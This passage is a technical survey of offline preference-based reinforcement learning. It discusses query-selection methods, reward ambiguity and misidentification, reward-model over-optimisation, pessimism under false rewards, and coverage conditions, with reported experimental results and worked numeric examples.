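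The paper also reports a test in which 15 people who had played video games before each compared 50 pairs of clips per game, across five Atari games. On Breakout, OPRIDE scored 256.7, compared with 153.7 for Information Directed Reward Learning and 125.9 for OPRL. It also scored highest on the other four games. The participants taught the normal aim of each game, so the experiment shows that the method can work with human answers, but it doesn't test an unusual preference.

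### Letting the user judge imagined clips

The most useful comparison may involve behaviour that nobody recorded. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, generate such behaviour with a learned model of the environment. Their method, Sim-OPRL, works as follows:

1. Train several dynamics models on the recordings. Where their predictions differ, treat the prediction as unreliable.
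2. Train several reward models on the user's answers so far.
3. For each reward model, find the policy that does best in the learned dynamics, with a penalty for unreliable predictions.
4. Run these policies in the learned dynamics. Choose two imagined trajectories, from different policies, on which the reward models disagree most.
5. Show them to the user, add the answer, and return to step 2.
6. When the budget runs out, train a final policy with penalties for uncertainty about both rewards and dynamics.

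The questioning is optimistic about rewards, because a policy remains a candidate if at least one reward model ranks it first. It is pessimistic about transitions, because the penalty steers the imagined clips away from unfamiliar situations. This makes sense because the user's answers can clarify what they want, but not where an untried action would lead. When Pace and colleagues removed the pessimism about transitions in a toy problem, performance fell.

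The table gives the number of comparisons each method needed to come within 20 points of the best possible policy on a 100-point scale. The method in the last column is not offline, because it can run new trials in the real environment.

| Environment | Most uncertain pairs in the dataset | Imagined pairs | Pairs from new real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star-shaped toy problem | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid | 66 | 49 | 32 |
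| Four rooms | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| Running robot | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis simulator | 642 | 225 | 75 |

Imagined clips cut the number of questions by almost two thirds in the sepsis simulator, by much more in the toy problem, and by 23 to 30 per cent in the other three environments. New trials reduced the number of questions in the sepsis simulator to 75, partly because they also corrected the dynamics model. Sim-OPRL cannot correct its model this way, and in the toy problem it needed more answers when the dataset was small or came from a poor behaviour policy.

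The user may also judge events that could never happen. For example, a clinician might compare two simulated patients, one of whom recovers quickly after a certain drug only because the dynamics model is wrong. The clinician sensibly prefers the patient who recovers. That answer is harmless if the reward model learns to reward the recovery. But if the reward model also takes the treatment as an input, it may learn to reward the drug. Training the final policy in the same faulty dynamics model would then reinforce the mistake. The penalty helps only if the dynamics models' predictions of the recovery differ, and they may all be wrong in the same way because they were trained on the same records.

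Imagined clips do have a practical advantage in medicine because, as Pace and colleagues point out, a hospital may find it easier to show experts synthetic patients than real records. Their sepsis patients came from a simulator, though, so the experiment didn't test whether clinicians would find clips based on real hospital data believable.

### Getting more from each answer

The algorithm can also ask fewer questions by inferring some answers from others. If the user prefers clip C to B and B to A, it can infer that they prefer C to A. Choi and colleagues use this to build a ranked list. The user compares each new clip with the middle clip in the list, then with the middle clip of the upper or lower half, and so on until the algorithm finds its place. The user may also call two clips equal.

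Ranking 16 clips this way takes at most 49 questions and yields 120 comparisons. The ranking also gives some information about the size of the differences. If A, B and C are ranked in that order, the gap between A and C must be bigger than the gap between A and B. Independent pairs rarely provide this information, since most clips appear in only one comparison.

The drawback of lists is less variety in the clips. In the experiments, lists used about 0.47 clips per answer, while *SeqRank*, an earlier method that builds much shorter lists, used about one. Even so, with 500 answers, lists had an average success rate of 74.8 per cent on the eight robot-arm tasks, against 61.8 per cent for SeqRank.

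Part of the improvement over ordinary methods came from a different preference formula. Choi and colleagues replace the exponentials in Bradley–Terry with the summed rewards themselves:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{R_1}{R_1 + R_2}$$

Returns of 2 and 1 now give a probability of 0.67 instead of 0.73. Fitting this formula spreads out the scores of the best clips, which makes excellent behaviour easier to tell from good behaviour. On one button-pressing task, success rose from 9.6 per cent to 12.9 per cent with the list alone, 36.9 per cent with the formula alone, and 67.2 per cent with both.

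One author then gave 200 answers for each method on a new button-pressing dataset. With the new formula, lists led to 90.7 per cent success and independent pairs to 43.3 per cent. The gap is large, but it comes from one person and one task.

Lists require the user's answers to be consistent. Someone might prefer a fast clip to a smooth one, the smooth one to a safe one, and the safe one to the fast one, because a different quality stands out each time. No ranking fits those answers, nor does any reward model that gives each clip a single score. Random mistakes seem less serious. On a lever-pulling task, lists with 30 per cent of the answers reversed still did better than independent pairs with none reversed.

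Each question also depends on the previous answer, so several people can't easily share the work on one list. Choosing new clips by disagreement improved the results on two tasks but worsened them on a third, perhaps because it kept selecting similar clips that were hard to tell apart.

### Borrowing answers from another task

It would be better still to ask no new questions. Liu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *PEARL*, try to transfer answers from an old task to a new one by matching their clips. They use *optimal transport*, a mathematical method for pairing up two collections at the lowest total cost. Clips from different tasks may not be directly comparable, so the cost depends on distances within each task:

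$$\min_T \sum_{i,i',j,j'} \big|d_{\text{old}}(x_i, x_{i'}) - d_{\text{new}}(y_j, y_{j'})\big|^2\, T_{ij}\, T_{i'j'}$$

T_ij is the strength of the match between old clip i and new clip j. A matching scores well when clips that are close together in the old task correspond to clips that are close together in the new one. The algorithm then gives each new pair a weighted average of the old answers, with the most weight on the old pairs that match it best, and rounds the result to a preference for one clip or the other.

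Suppose the old task has two successful clips that lie 1 unit apart and two failures that lie 4 units apart. In the new task, clips A and B are 1 unit apart and clips C and D are 4 units apart. If the distances between the two pairs are all equal, the best matching assigns the successes to A and B, so the algorithm infers that the user prefers A and B to C and D. This works if successes look more alike than failures in both tasks. If the good clips in the new task are the more varied ones, every label is reversed.

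In the experiments, the old task supplied only four clips. On average, 74.9 per cent of the transferred labels were correct, with a range of 63.2 to 87.0 per cent across ten pairs of tasks. Guessing would give 50 per cent. To limit the damage from wrong labels, Liu and colleagues train a reward model that predicts both a reward and its uncertainty. Policies trained this way succeeded 78.1 per cent of the time, compared with 71.2 per cent for policies trained with an ordinary reward model on the same transferred labels. An established method that used labels computed from the true reward reached 83.8 per cent.

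These results depend on the two tasks sharing the same set of actions, and transfer gets worse as the tasks become less alike. They also depend on recordings that were unusually suitable for the new task. For the four Meta-World targets, Liu and colleagues collected the recordings by training a robot on the target task itself, with 2,000 to 8,000 computer-generated labels. The transferred answers therefore replaced only the labels for the final stage.

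The method also works poorly for a user who wants something different in the same environment. Suppose an earlier user preferred counter-clockwise laps and a new one prefers clockwise laps. The distances between the clips haven't changed, so the best match for each clip is itself, and the algorithm returns the old user's answers. PEARL can transfer a preference for success from one task to another, but it can't detect that the preference has changed.

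### When the answers fit more than one goal

Even honest, well-chosen answers can leave the goal unclear. Suppose a user wants a robot waiter to keep its tray level. In the recordings, the robot always keeps the tray level when it moves slowly and always tilts it when it moves fast. Clip A has three slow, level steps and clip B has one. If the user prefers A, three very different reward models fit that preference equally well.

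| Reward for a level step | Reward for a slow step | Return of A | Return of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | −4 | 3 | 1 |

All three models give A a 0.88 chance of winning under Bradley–Terry because the two features are always equal in the recordings. The return is therefore (w₁ + w₂) times the number of slow, level steps, so the answers can reveal only the sum of the weights. More comparisons from the same recordings wouldn't separate them. But if a robot can move slowly with a tilted tray, the first model would give that behaviour no reward and the second would give it full reward.

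If a few recordings do show a slow robot tilting its tray, one good question could show whether the user cares about the level tray or the slow speed. Choosing questions by how much the reward models disagree will find that question only if some models reward the level tray and others reward the slow speed. Networks that differ only in their starting values may all learn whichever feature is easier, and they would then agree on the wrong answer.

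Chen, Toyer and Shkurti tested this kind of confusion in small grid worlds in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024). In some of their tasks, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and calms when it stops. In recordings where the agent goes straight to the goal and stops, calm water is a good sign that it has arrived, so a reward model can learn to reward standing still anywhere. In other tasks, the goal has a misleading position or colour in 90 per cent of the training cases.

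Choosing pairs by information gain scored lower than ordinary preference learning on four of the six tasks. Chen and colleagues did better by combining information gain with a ranked list. In a grid with lava, their method averaged 17.65, compared with 8.70 for ordinary preference learning. The averages mostly reflect how many of the five runs learned the wrong goal. The statistical evidence for the improvement is weak, as they acknowledge, and every method failed on a task that involved finding a door. The policies also learned through new trials after the offline reward learning, so these scores don't come from a fully offline system.

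This problem is an example of *reward ambiguity*, in which more than one reward function would produce the same data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) explains that no amount of preference data can distinguish two rewards that give the same preferences over trajectories. This need not matter, because the two rewards may also lead to the same policy. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore also considers how much ambiguity an application can tolerate.

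Comparing clips of equal length can't reveal a constant added to every reward, and whether that constant matters depends on the task. In a task that never ends, such as circling the maze, it makes no difference to the best policy. But if the task ends when the robot reaches a door, the robot does best to hurry there when each step earns −0.1, and to stay away as long as possible when each step earns +0.1. Two ten-step clips from before the robot reaches the door would tie under either reward, so the user would have to compare attempts of different lengths to show which one they meant.

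### Accurate predictions, wrong behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found that a reward model can correctly predict answers set aside to test it and still produce terrible behaviour. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, they trained reward models on 52,326 computer-generated comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks, far more than any single user would provide.

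| Task | Correct predictions on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Fast movement correlated slightly with reward in the training data, and spinning was far faster than any of the compared trajectories. Under the learned reward, the spinning policy scored 45.0 and the good policy scored 3.4, so the policy training had worked and the fault was in the reward.

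The feeding robot made a subtler mistake because nearly all the training trajectories brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. When the spoon is 8, 3 or 0 centimetres in front of the mouth, a reward of minus the distance gives −8, −3 and 0. So does a reward of minus the signed position, which is positive in front of the face and negative behind it. Ten centimetres behind the mouth, the first reward is −10 and the second is +10. The learned reward resembled the second, so the robot tried to move the spoon behind the person's head.

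When Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward model, success at feeding fell from 97.3 to 4.0 per cent. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0 per cent of the time without seeing the food, so the robot needed the hidden information only to learn the goal, not to carry it out.

Errors in the answers also did more harm than one would expect from the accuracy figures. Some reward models that predicted 99.5 per cent of the validation answers correctly led to worse behaviour than others that predicted 98.5 per cent. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved reaching but didn't fix feeding, because there the model had misused a relevant input, the position of the spoon.

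These policies learned by running new trials in a simulator, which let them move far from the compared trajectories. An offline policy that stays close to its recordings would have less opportunity to do so, and might never spin the arm if no recording contains fast spinning. But penalising a policy for leaving the training distribution doesn't guarantee this protection. When Tien and colleagues tried it, performance got even worse because the policy exploited the penalty as well.

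They also suggest asking for more comparisons as learning proceeds, so that the person can correct strange behaviour when it appears. Offline, the closest substitute is to show the user what the policy would do in a learned model of the environment. A caregiver who saw a simulated spoon go behind a patient's head would reject that behaviour. However, Sim-OPRL avoids unfamiliar transitions when it creates clips, so it might never show the caregiver this mistake.

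### Optimising a reward model too far

A reward model that slightly improves a policy at first may harm it if training continues. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines *over-optimisation* as the range in which a higher learned reward means a lower true reward. The standard experiment, from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), used language models and replaced human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model, so the true reward was known throughout. As training moved the policy away from its starting point, the true reward rose and then fell.

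*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the curve as

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two policies' choices differ. The constants α and β depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the true reward peaks at about 1.36 when d is 2.7, then falls back to zero, its level before training, when d reaches 7.4.

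The 2024 paper found that the same curve also fits language-model methods without a separate reward model, so skipping the reward model doesn't remove the problem. The paper used another model's judgments as a stand-in for the true reward. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as response length, and correcting for length didn't prevent over-optimisation.

The exact curve may be different for robots and mazes, but the same problem is harder to handle offline. The learned reward keeps rising after actual performance peaks, so the developer can't use it to decide when to stop. Someone with access to the environment could test the policy now and then and keep the best version, which isn't possible offline. Staying close to the recordings reduces the risk, but a new preference may require behaviour far from them.

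OPRIDE's lower discount factor is meant to limit this damage. In each batch, the factor is 0.7 instead of 0.99 for the 30 per cent of transitions whose values are most uncertain. After ten such transitions in a row, a later reward has a weight of 0.03 instead of 0.90.

*OPRIDE* also reports that this discount works much better than subtracting a penalty from uncertain rewards, averaging 83.5 against 46.6 on the seven tasks. But the penalty's scores are identical to those listed elsewhere in the paper for a penalty with random questions. The comparison therefore seems to change the questions as well as the form of pessimism, so the discount probably explains only part of the improvement. The results also depend on the 30 per cent setting. On a task of picking objects from a bin, the score was 93.3 at 30 per cent, 71.4 at 10 per cent and 73.2 at 50 per cent. The researchers could compare these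 settings in a simulator, but a user with only old recordings would have to choose one without testing it.

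## Does the new preference steer the behaviour, or do the old data?

A robot that hops forward after training on someone's comparisons might have done so without them. If all the recordings show forward hopping, almost any training that stays close to them will produce it. One way to check is to discard the comparisons, give every recorded step the same reward and train again. If the score barely falls, the preference had little effect on the behaviour.

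Shin and colleagues ran this check on 17 D4RL datasets before testing OPRL. They trained policies with either the true reward, zero reward everywhere, or a constant reward equal to the dataset's average. The table shows some of their results for advantage-weighted regression, averaged over three random seeds. "Medium" data come from a partly trained controller.

| Dataset | True reward | Constant reward | Zero reward | Random policy | Loss without the reward |
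|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 | 87.3% |
| Larger maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 | 86.3% |
| Merging traffic, random data | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 | 57.7% |
| Running robot, medium data | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 | −285.8 | 2.5% |
| Hopping robot, medium data | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 | 0% |
| Hopping robot, random data | 123.3 | 129.8 | 29.1 | 18.3 | 0% |

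Shin and colleagues calculate the loss by subtracting the best of the three scores that need no reward information (constant reward, zero reward and random policy) from the true-reward score. They divide the difference by the gap between the true-reward score and the worst of the three, and count negative results as zero. For the small maze this is (104.4 − 56.5) / (104.4 − 49.5), or about 87 per cent. The raw score falls by only about half, but a random policy scores 49.5, so the policy trained without the true reward keeps very little of the advantage over random behaviour.

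When all rewards are zero, advantage-weighted regression is the same as imitation, because every return R and every average V is zero and each recorded action gets a weight of e⁰ = 1. The recorded trips in the mazes are random, so a policy that imitates them doesn't head for any particular place.

The hopping results are less clear than the 0 per cent loss suggests. On random data, the constant reward scored 129.8 but the zero reward scored only 29.1. An attempt ends when the robot falls, so a positive constant reward favours staying upright, which is a large part of the task. Results on expert data can mislead too. Even with the true reward, the running robot scored only 467.8 after training on expert recordings, compared with 4,096 on medium ones, so removing the reward could hardly lower its score.

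Even so, a good score on a dataset like these is poor evidence that the preference affected the behaviour. On the medium hopping data, OPRL's learned reward reached about 94 on a scale where the true reward scores 100, while the constant reward works out at about 104.

### Why a false reward can still work

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. It starts with a small grid world that contains a key worth +1 and lava worth −1. Recordings stop early if the agent touches the lava and otherwise run to full length. An agent that reaches the key can stay there forever.

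A pessimistic algorithm trained on these recordings learned the same policy from three false rewards: zero everywhere, random numbers, and the true reward with its sign reversed. That policy went to the key, whereas plain imitation failed.

The algorithm lowers the value of rarely recorded actions and assigns the worst possible value to anything beyond the end of a recording. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that any situation outside the data has a value of −100. Under the negated reward, staying at the key gives a reward of −1 per step. Touching the lava on the third step gives a reward of 0.81 after discounting, but the recording stops there, which adds 0.9³ × (−100), or −72.9. The discounted totals are −10 for the key and about −72.1 for the lava, so the policy goes to the key even though the negated reward is higher for the lava.

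Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the following problem:

$$\max_\pi V^{\pi}_{\tilde r} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^{\pi}_{c} \le 0$$

Here r̃ is the reward recorded in the dataset, whether or not it is correct. The cost c is 1 for a state-action pair missing from the data and 0 otherwise, so V_c is a discounted count of the steps outside the data. The policy earns as much of this reward as it can while staying within the data. Li and colleagues call this tendency the *survival instinct* and derive safety guarantees from it.

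Imitation doesn't have this tendency because it copies actions one step at a time. An action that is common in the data can still lead to a state the data don't cover.

Staying within the data is useful only if the behaviour found there is good. Li and colleagues define *positive data bias* to measure this. They consider a set of possible rewards, true or false. For each reward, they take the policies that nearly solve the constrained problem above and measure how far the worst of them falls short of the best policy on the true task. If the largest shortfall across these rewards is ε, the bias is 1/ε, so a shortfall of 0.5 gives a bias of 2 and no shortfall gives an infinite bias.

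Recordings of an optimal policy have an infinite bias, because the only way to stay within the recorded behaviour is to behave optimally. Poor recordings can also have a positive bias if the worst attempts end early, as in the grid world. Robot data often have this bias because a fall ends the attempt, and medical data may have it because doctors intervene before a patient is seriously harmed.

The definition depends on the true task as well as the recordings, so the same dataset can have a strong positive bias for the person who collected it and none for someone who wants something else.

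### False rewards on thirty datasets

To test the explanation, Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents, including those used to choose settings. They applied five algorithms to 15 D4RL datasets of robot movement and 15 Meta-World datasets of robot-arm tasks. Two, ATAC and PSPI, are provably pessimistic. Two others, IQL and CQL, are popular in practice, and the fifth is the Decision Transformer. The table gives ATAC's scores on five of the movement datasets, where 100 is roughly an expert's score.

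| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | True reward | Zero reward | Random reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping, medium | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Walking, medium | 62.0 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Running, expert | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |
| Hopping, medium-replay | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Running, medium-expert | 64.4 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

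On the medium hopping data, ATAC's policies scored higher when trained on any of the false rewards than on the true one, and roughly doubled the score of the recorded behaviour. The recorded attempts lasted 457 steps on average, while the policies trained on false rewards all stayed up for almost the full 1,000. Longer attempts in these recordings nearly always score higher, so avoiding early endings was enough to score well.

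Training with false rewards worked much worse on the last two datasets. The medium-replay data come from many different policies, some of which stayed upright without moving forward well, so a policy could stay within the data and still behave in many different ways. In the running task, no attempt ends early and every recording lasts 1,000 steps, so survival doesn't favour the fast runs over the slow ones in the medium-expert set.

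Across the nine medium, medium-replay and medium-expert datasets for the three robots, ATAC's scores total 759 with the true reward, 630 with zero reward and 540 with the negated reward. The recorded behaviour totals 416. OPPO, a method by Kang and colleagues that represents a preference as a list of numbers, totalled 718 on nine datasets from the same collection. The algorithms and settings differ, so the gap between 630 and 718 does not measure how much the preferences contributed. But ATAC's score with zero reward suggests that most of a total like OPPO's may come from the recordings.

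Li and colleagues tuned their algorithms in a way that helped the policies trained on false rewards. For each algorithm, dataset and reward, they ran policies trained with different degrees of pessimism in the environment and kept the best setting. Someone with only old recordings could not do this. The tuning was also unreliable in at least one case. On one hopping dataset with random rewards, PSPI scored 101.1 during tuning but 58.8 in the final test.

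They also removed the moments when the hopping and walking robots fall, because falling would otherwise have been one way to stay within the data. This removal may make CQL look more sensitive to rewards than it is. On the medium walking data, CQL scored 81.4 with the true reward and 2.0 with zero reward. But it scored only 2.1 with the true reward and the falls removed, so the missing transitions are enough to explain the collapse. The same change barely affected ATAC.

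In the robot-arm tasks, a marker at the end of each successful recording took the place of falls. The marker makes the algorithm treat a successful state as lasting forever, whereas failed attempts are cut off after 500 steps. With this marker, ATAC inserted a peg 82 per cent of the time with the true reward and 92 per cent of the time with the negated one. Even when the reward was false, the recordings still showed which attempts had succeeded. Li and colleagues point out that the usual version of these tasks has no marker and in general no positive bias. The algorithm also has to be pessimistic enough to benefit from that bias. IQL's success rate on the peg task fell from 60 per cent with the true reward to 11 per cent with the negated one.

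### What this means for a new preference

Li and colleagues present these results mainly as good news, because an algorithm can succeed despite a badly specified reward, but they are a problem for someone with a new preference. The hopping robot's true reward consists of points for staying upright and moving forward, minus a small penalty for effort. A user might want the negated version, perhaps because the robot should stop or back away. After training on that negated reward, the robot would still score 91.5 on the old task, higher than when it was trained on the old task's own reward.

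When the recordings differ, the reward can change how the running robot behaves. On the medium-expert data, ATAC scored 91.5 with the true reward and 41.0 with the negated one, while the expert recordings average 88.1 and the medium ones 40.7. ATAC seems to have selected the expert running under the true reward and the medium running under the negated one. The negated reward did not make the robot stand still or run backwards.

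This creates a trade-off in choosing data. When the recordings show only a narrow range of good behaviour, a wrong reward does little harm, but a new preference also has little effect. More varied recordings allow a new preference to change the behaviour, but they also make errors in the reward more harmful. On the medium hopping data, replacing the true reward with its negation did not lower ATAC's score, but on the more varied medium-replay data it lowered the score by 53 points. A learned reward based on ten answers will contain errors, so varied data helps only if the answers are good enough to identify the preferred behaviour.

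An algorithm that is unaffected by false rewards can also be hard to redirect. The Decision Transformer scored between 78.3 and 81.1 on the running medium-expert data whichever reward it received, including the negated one. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because it doesn't explicitly maximise returns. A user who wanted slow running would still have got fast running, even though the dataset contains plenty of slow runs.

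Li and colleagues warn that the data may be biased against what the user wants, in which case even the right reward would fail to produce the right behaviour. They add that offline learning can reproduce social biases in the data, such as racial or gender bias, and that relabelling cannot easily correct them.

A one-step example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a new drug works for 70 per cent of patients in each of two groups, but doctors have given it to 1,000 patients in the first group and only 10 in the second. An older drug works for 50 per cent, with 1,000 recorded uses in each group. With the margin of error used earlier for the choice between two options, the new drug's low estimate is 0.66 in the first group and 0.27 in the second. The older drug's is 0.46 in both. Under a pessimistic rule, the first group therefore gets the new drug and the second gets the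 older one, although the reward counts every recovery equally. Relabelling the records wouldn't help, because the reward was already correct and the second group would still have only ten records of the new drug.

### When competent recordings are rare

*OPRIDE* reports the same false-reward test on datasets with far fewer competent trajectories. For each robot-arm task, only 50 of the 1,000 trajectories come from a competent scripted controller with noise. The other 950 come from a version of that controller that acts at random 80 per cent of the time. In Li and colleagues' robot-arm data, every trajectory came from the scripted controller, usually with noise. The table shows results for false rewards and for OPRIDE's reward, which was learned from ten comparisons.

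| Task | Zero reward | Random reward | Negated reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a coffee cup | 7.6 | 5.8 | 0.7 | 59.4 |
| Disassembling | 9.3 | 16.8 | 10.1 | 26.6 |
| Hammering | 38.1 | 46.1 | 22.6 | 50.3 |
| Pushing an object | 57.5 | 34.4 | 4.6 | 59.1 |
| Pushing past a wall | 81.9 | 80.1 | 17.6 | 102.2 |
| Soccer | 33.3 | 41.1 | 44.0 | 45.4 |
| Sweeping | 29.0 | 29.0 | 24.9 | 78.5 |

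The comparisons clearly mattered in the sweeping and coffee cup tasks. In soccer, however, the learned reward scored only 1.4 points higher than the negated one, and in pushing an object it scored only 1.6 points higher than zero reward. Over the seven tasks, the learned reward averaged 60.2 and zero reward 36.7. Even with competent recordings this rare, a policy with no reward information reached about three fifths of the learned reward's average score.

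A poor learned reward can also do worse than a reward of zero. With ten comparisons, OPRL scored 6.8 on sweeping and 10.6 on pushing an object, below the zero reward's 29.0 and 57.5. Different learning algorithms may explain some of this gap. According to the paper's main text, the false-reward policies used the same algorithm as OPRIDE, but its appendix lists Li and colleagues' own code for them.

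In all seven tasks, the competent recordings already showed the desired behaviour. The test can therefore show that using comparisons is better than using no reward, but not that comparisons could steer the robot towards different behaviour. Teaching opposite preferences from a single dataset is a better test of that. In Shin and colleagues' CartPole experiment, the same random recordings produced one policy that spins the pole clockwise and another that spins it counter-clockwise, a difference that the recordings alone can't explain.

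### Adding data from other tasks

A user often has a little data with rewards for the new task and many recordings from other tasks. Each transition in those recordings needs a reward before an ordinary algorithm can use it. The simplest solution, from *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, is to give every one of these transitions the lowest possible reward, scaled here to zero.

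Many of those labels will be wrong, and the damage depends on how the two kinds of data mix. Suppose a state and action with a true reward of 1 appear 10 times in the labelled data and 90 times in the rest, where they get a reward of 0. Their average reward in the combined dataset is then 0.1. If one in ten examples of every state and action has its true label, all average rewards shrink by the same factor and the best policy stays the same. But suppose a mediocre action has a true reward of 0.6 and a good one has a true reward of 1, and the true labels cover half of the mediocre action's examples and only 1 per cent of the good one's. Their averages become 0.30 and 0.01, so the mediocre action looks far better.

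The paper's guarantee weighs this *reward bias* against *sampling error*, the error that comes from having too little data. The learned policy does at least as well as the combined recordings, minus the reward bias and the sampling error, plus whatever offline learning improves. More recordings reduce the sampling error but can increase the bias. The paper describes several situations in which the exchange is worthwhile:

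- The labelled data are a random sample of all the data, so the fraction with labels is the same everywhere.
- The labelled data are close to expert level and the rest are poor. Zero is then nearly the right label for most of the rest.
- The unlabelled data are both good and plentiful, so adding them raises the quality of the behaviour that training starts from.
- The task is long and the store is very large. If H = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective length of the task, the sampling error grows with H² and the reward bias only with H.

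The last condition is demanding because, in the paper's analysis, removing one factor of H from the sampling error requires a combined dataset on the order of H² times as large as the labelled one. At γ = 0.99, H is 100, so the combined dataset must be about 10,000 times as large. When the store isn't much larger than the labelled data, the bias should outweigh the benefit, according to the paper.

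Labelling the unlabelled store with zero reward is especially risky for a new preference if the store contains the behaviour the user wants. In the maze, for example, a few labelled clips might show the ball circling on the left side, while all the good clips of the right side are in the unlabelled store. The zero labels would then make the right half of the lap appear to have no value.

The paper's remedy keeps the zero labels but gives more weight to stored transitions with high values under a pessimistic estimate. It borrows this weighting scheme from *conservative data sharing*, a 2021 method originally meant for data with correct rewards. The weighting leaves less data to learn from but reduces both the reward bias and the mismatch between the store and the new task. Because the value estimates come from the labelled data, the scheme may underweight useful transitions that the labels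 provide little information about.

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, predict the missing rewards instead. Prediction alone tends to overrate some transitions, which undermines the pessimism of the algorithm that uses them. They therefore train several reward models on the labelled data and subtract a penalty where the models disagree:

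$$\hat r(s,a) = \max\big(\mu(s,a) - k\,\sigma(s,a),\; 0\big)$$

The reward is max(0, μ − kσ), where μ is the models' average prediction, σ is the standard deviation between the models, and k sets the strength of the penalty. With k = 2 and an average of 0.8, a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a reward of 0.6, and a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a reward of zero. The models disagree more when labels are scarce or the stored data look very different from the labelled data, so in those cases the method turns into zero labelling.

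For problems in which rewards and dynamics are linear functions of known features, Hu and colleagues prove a bound on the policy's shortfall. In simplified form it is

$$\text{shortfall} \le \frac{A}{\sqrt{N_0 C_0 + N_1 C_1}} + \frac{B}{\sqrt{N_0 C_0}}$$

N₀ and N₁ are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled transitions. C₀ and C₁ measure how well each set covers the best policy, where higher means better coverage. A and B depend on the problem and, weakly, on the amount of data. Suppose there are 100 labelled transitions and 9,900 unlabelled ones with equally good coverage. Apart from that weak dependence, adding the unlabelled data cuts the first part of the bound to a tenth but leaves the second part unchanged. The second part comes from uncertainty about the reward, which only new labels can reduce.

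The bound assumes numerical rewards as labels, and ten comparisons carry much less information. *OPRIDE* includes a more relevant test, which runs Preference Transformer with and without Hu and colleagues' penalty, using ten comparisons per task. Preference Transformer is a reward model that uses the same kind of network as many language models. The penalty raised the score for picking objects from a bin from 31.9 to 53.4 and the score for sliding a plate from 4.9 to 37.3, but it lowered the score for pushing past a wall from 74.8 to 3.4. The average over all 24 robot-arm tasks in the paper fell slightly, from 35.6 to 33.4.

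The wall result is odd, because if the penalty had only wiped out the learned reward, the score should have been about the same as the 81.9 that zero reward achieved on that task. *OPRIDE* attributes such losses to over-optimisation that the penalty fails to prevent.

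## What must the old data cover for the new preference to be met?

The bound by Hu and colleagues contains numbers for how well each set of recordings covers the best policy, with higher numbers meaning better coverage. Most of the theory turns this round and uses a *concentrability coefficient*, which is higher when coverage is worse. Let d^π(s, a) be the share of its steps that a policy π spends taking action a in state s, and let μ(s, a) be the same share for the offline dataset. In its simplest form, the coefficient is

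$$C(\pi) = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

If a policy spends 20 per cent of its steps turning left at a certain junction, and that turn makes up 2 per cent of the steps in the recordings, the ratio for that turn is 10. C(π) is the largest such ratio. It equals 1 if the policy behaves exactly as in the recordings, and is infinite if the policy ever does something that isn't in them.

A stricter version takes the largest value of C(π) over all policies. Suppose a robot makes a single choice, and in the recordings it went left 90 per cent of the time, straight on 9 per cent and right 1 per cent. The coefficient is 1/0.9, or about 1.1, for always going left, about 11 for always going straight on, and 100 for always going right. The coefficient for all policies is therefore 100.

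The data must cover the best policy for the *new* preference. These same recordings are very good for a user who wants the robot to go left and very poor for a user who wants it to go right. If the robot had chosen at random, the coefficient would be 3 for both users. Choosing at random is a sensible way to collect data for an unknown preference when every choice is this easy to reach.

### Why pessimism needs only the target policy covered

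Let V(π) be the true value of a policy and V̂(π) an estimate from the data. A method picks the policy π̂ with the highest estimate. Its shortfall against a target policy π\* splits into three parts:

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) = \big[V(\pi^*) - \hat V(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat V(\pi^*) - \hat V(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat V(\hat\pi) - V(\hat\pi)\big]$$

The middle part is never positive, because π̂ has the highest estimate. The last part is how much the method overestimates π̂. Any policy could turn out to be π̂, and picking the highest estimate favours policies that are overestimated. We can therefore be sure that the last part is small only if the data cover every policy.

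Pessimism removes the last part by using an estimate V̂ that never exceeds the true value, so V̂(π̂) − V(π̂) cannot be positive either. Only the error on the target policy remains, so the data need to cover only that policy. Jiang and Xie's result for a one-step choice, described earlier, is the simplest case.

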